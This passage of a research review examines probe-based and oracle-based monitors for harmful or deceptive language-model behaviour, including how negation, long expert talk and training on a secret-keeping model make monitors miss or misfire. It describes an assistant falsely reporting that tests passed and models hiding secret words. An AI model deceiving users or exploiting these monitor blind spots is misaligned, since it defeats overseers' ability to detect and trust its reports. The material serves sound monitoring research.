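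He and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, tried to make a probe rely on sustained evidence. Earlier probes raised false alarms on harmless expert conversations even after training on plenty of harmless material from the same field. The new training method averages the probe's readings over windows of 16 tokens, then scores a conversation by the mean of its eight highest windows. It also penalises uneven readings in harmless conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the new probe caught about 36 percent more harmful exchanges than the earlier probes did.

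A single isolated spike can meet the eight-window requirement by itself, because a new window ends at every token and the spike falls into 16 overlapping windows. Windows that don't overlap would be a stricter test of sustained evidence. But He and colleagues still report that long professional conversations full of technical terms produce a sustained signal too, and non-overlapping windows wouldn't solve that problem.

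### Combining several signals

A developer could instead require several signals before the monitor raises an alarm. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for 23 elements, such as making a threat, building trust and discussing taxes, and wrote rules that combine them. The rule for a tax scam requires both a threat and the topic of taxation, so a lecture on tax law should not trigger it.

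Models can partly raise or lower a concept's signal when told to, and Rozenfeld and colleagues used this to get clearer training examples. They asked the model to "think about" an element while revising a text that contained it, which made the element easier to detect than when the model just read the text.

The tests covered nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, each with 500 harmless conversations on closely related topics. The rules flagged at most 2 percent of the harmless conversations in any category, while a classifier trained on each kind of misuse as a whole flagged up to 35 percent. On ordinary conversations from two public collections, the rules flagged 8.8 percent in one and 0.8 percent in the other. A rate of 8.8 percent is far too high for a large service. It is also odd that the monitor did worse on that collection than on conversations chosen to confuse it. The most likely reason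 is that the same language model wrote both the training examples and the confusing conversations.

Unrelated elements can also satisfy the rules together, because most of the experiments counted an element as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation. A threat in one story and a question about taxes an hour later would satisfy the tax rule. A shorter window would help, but it would miss scams that develop slowly.

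A monitor for deception might combine signals for the concept, for negation and for who is speaking. The two speaker-specific emotion vectors in Claude suggest that a speaker signal is available, at least for emotions. If the monitor raised an alert only when it detected deception by the assistant and no negation, a "not" that belonged to another clause would suppress the alert. Worse, so would a model's false statement that "I did not deceive you". Negation should therefore suppress an alert only when the text describes someone else's behaviour.

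A rule that requires more signals also misses more cases. If three detectors each catch 90 percent of cases and their mistakes are independent, only 73 percent of cases trigger all three. None of the rules in Rozenfeld and colleagues' main experiments contained a "not", so we don't yet know how well a rule with negation works in practice.

### How the instruments compare on hard negatives

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the usual benchmark for comparing instruments. It covers 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. Its hard negatives use an ambiguous word in the wrong sense, such as a mention of a savings bank when the concept is river banks. Simple differences of averages were among the best methods for detecting concepts, and SAE features were not competitive.

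*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) used ten of these concepts to compare three instruments on the larger Gemma model: the concept vector from the language-model agent described earlier, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), and the SAE feature whose label defined the concept.

| Instrument | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
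| Agent's concept vector | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The oracle was nearly as good as the agent overall but fell much further behind on hard negatives, which suggests that it relied more on topic or vocabulary. However, the comparison is small, with only two to eight hard negatives per concept, so a single text can determine half of the score. Pooling also differed, as the oracle received an average over the text while the other two instruments used the maximum.

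The agent can search a database of 26 million activations, and the paper credits the agent's success on several tasks to retrieval. For this task, though, the agent was instructed to write its own contrasting sentences, so the result is better evidence that well-chosen contrasts help than that retrieval does. The SAE's poor result may be partly due to its labels. If a feature's automatic label is wrong, the benchmark penalises the feature for detecting what it really represents.

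A savings bank and a river bank are different concepts, but "she did not deceive him" and "she deceived him" concern the same one. An instrument could therefore score perfectly on hard negatives like "savings bank" and still treat a denial as an assertion.

### Decoders that answer in words

An activation oracle can in principle report a concept's status directly. The researcher inserts activations at reserved places in the oracle's prompt and asks a question about them in ordinary language. The researcher can ask whether a text involves deception, and also who deceived whom or whether the text denies that any deception occurred. The decoder that described Gemma's activations while Gemma copied sentences also produces text, but it writes a free description instead of answering a question.

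An oracle may learn from its training to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. They then trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the secret-keeping copies. In the clearest case, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model was the worst at finding "leaf".

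| Oracle's training | Named the exact word | Gave the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Probes could still find the secret word inside the oracle that failed to name it, so the information had reached the oracle. The oracle plausibly learned to ignore the word because it was present in nearly every training activation but rarely useful for the answer. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, because those models were harder for every oracle to read.

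This matters for monitoring because a developer would naturally train an oracle on the same model it will be used to check. If that model had a constant tendency to deceive, the oracle might learn to ignore it. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model, and testing it on copies with known secrets, would reduce this risk. If an oracle has not passed such a test, its answer of "no deception" is weak evidence.

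### A second check on flagged cases

Oracles, agents and large language models are too slow or expensive to examine every response, but they can examine the ones a probe flags. In the earlier example of a service with ten deceptive responses in a million, the monitor raised about 19,800 false alarms and nine genuine ones. If a second check dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms and confirmed eight of the genuine ones, about one in 125 of the remaining alarms would be genuine, instead of one in 2,200. The gain would be smaller if the second check made the same mistakes as the probe, which is likely if both respond to vocabulary.

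*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested a system that accepts prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. One version beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

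But Flash was worse than the probe at recognising harmless talk. It flagged 14.1 percent of the short hard negatives and 19.7 percent of the longer conversations, about twice the probe's rates. The probe was trained on hard negatives, while Flash had only a written prompt, so a newer model or a better prompt might reverse the result. Still, a developer can't assume that the more expensive check is better at telling talk from intent.

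Flagging the highest scores without a second check is also risky here, because a long expert discussion can score very high. It would be safer to send every alarm to the second check and to give that check information the probe lacks, such as records of what the model did.

### A test that separates status from behaviour

A reader with access to an open model could test a deception monitor by having the model work as a coding assistant and report on its tests, with the same deadline pressure in every case.

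| What happened | What the assistant reports | Is it deceiving the user? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests ran and passed | They passed | No |
| The tests never ran | They passed | Yes |
| The tests never ran | They never ran | No |

A monitor needs both the record of events and the wording of the report to pick out the lie, because the record alone can't separate the last two cases and the wording alone can't separate the first two.

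Each case then appears in seven versions, which differ in a sentence that the user asks the assistant to proofread earlier in the conversation. The sentence is about people unconnected with the tests. It asserts a deception, negates it, describes a failed attempt, imagines it, quotes the word, forbids mentioning it, or concerns something else, such as painting a fence. Each scenario therefore has 21 conversations, and 100 scenarios with different tasks and wording give 2,100.

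The model should write the reports itself. If the experimenter supplies them, the experiment may only measure whether the monitor recognises a lie that the model is reading. The experimenter can sample many replies and keep those that fit the three cases, then ask the model in a separate copy of the conversation whether the tests ran, to confirm that it had the information.

The experimenter should set the threshold on ordinary conversations, for example at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and keep it fixed. Any training examples should come from different scenarios than the test examples and should leave out one status at a time, to test whether the monitor works on a kind of talk it wasn't trained on. The experimenter should report false-alarm and miss rates for each of the seven versions, because an overall AUROC would hide the most useful patterns.

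| Pattern of errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| False alarms on every version except the fence | The monitor responds to the word or topic |
| False alarms mainly when the sentence asserts a deception | It tracks what the text claims, not what the model does |
| Missed lies mainly when the sentence contains "not" | A negation elsewhere cancels the signal |
| Equal alarms whenever the tests never ran | It responds to the event, not to the false report |

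Each version contains 200 honest conversations. If the monitor flags none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, since the upper limit after zero errors in n trials is roughly 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 honest conversations per version with no false alarms.

Testers should run simpler detectors on the same conversations, including a classifier that counts words, a language model that reads the transcript, and a direct question to the assistant about whether its report was true. For monitors of harmful requests, the model's own refusals are another baseline, because a probe that catches only what the model already refuses adds little protection. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared such monitors with refusals at the same false-alarm rate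 and found that the monitors worked no better.

A steering check can test whether the monitor's direction affects the deception. The experimenter subtracts the direction while the assistant writes its report on tests that never ran, and counts how often the assistant still claims that they passed. Subtracting a random direction of the same length shows how much of any change comes from the disturbance alone. Adding the monitor's direction in the honest cases should produce false reports, not just remarks about liars. A monitor that fails this check may still be useful as an alarm. In all seven models in *Detection Without Correction*, the probe could detect errors that steering along its direction failed to correct.

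Steering can also show what changes the monitor's verdict. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured how the activations of Qwen3Guard, a language model that judges whether requests are harmful, changed on average as the wording of a request became more explicit. It then added half of that change to the activations for other harmful requests, leaving their text unchanged. The share of these requests that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26 to 91 percent, while random directions left it between 26 and 28 percent. A direction built from 450 harmless prompts raised it to 70 percent, so explicit wording alone produced much of the effect. An equivalent test for a deception monitor would be to build a direction from sentences that quote the word "deceive", add it to the activations for the honest reports, and count the new alarms.
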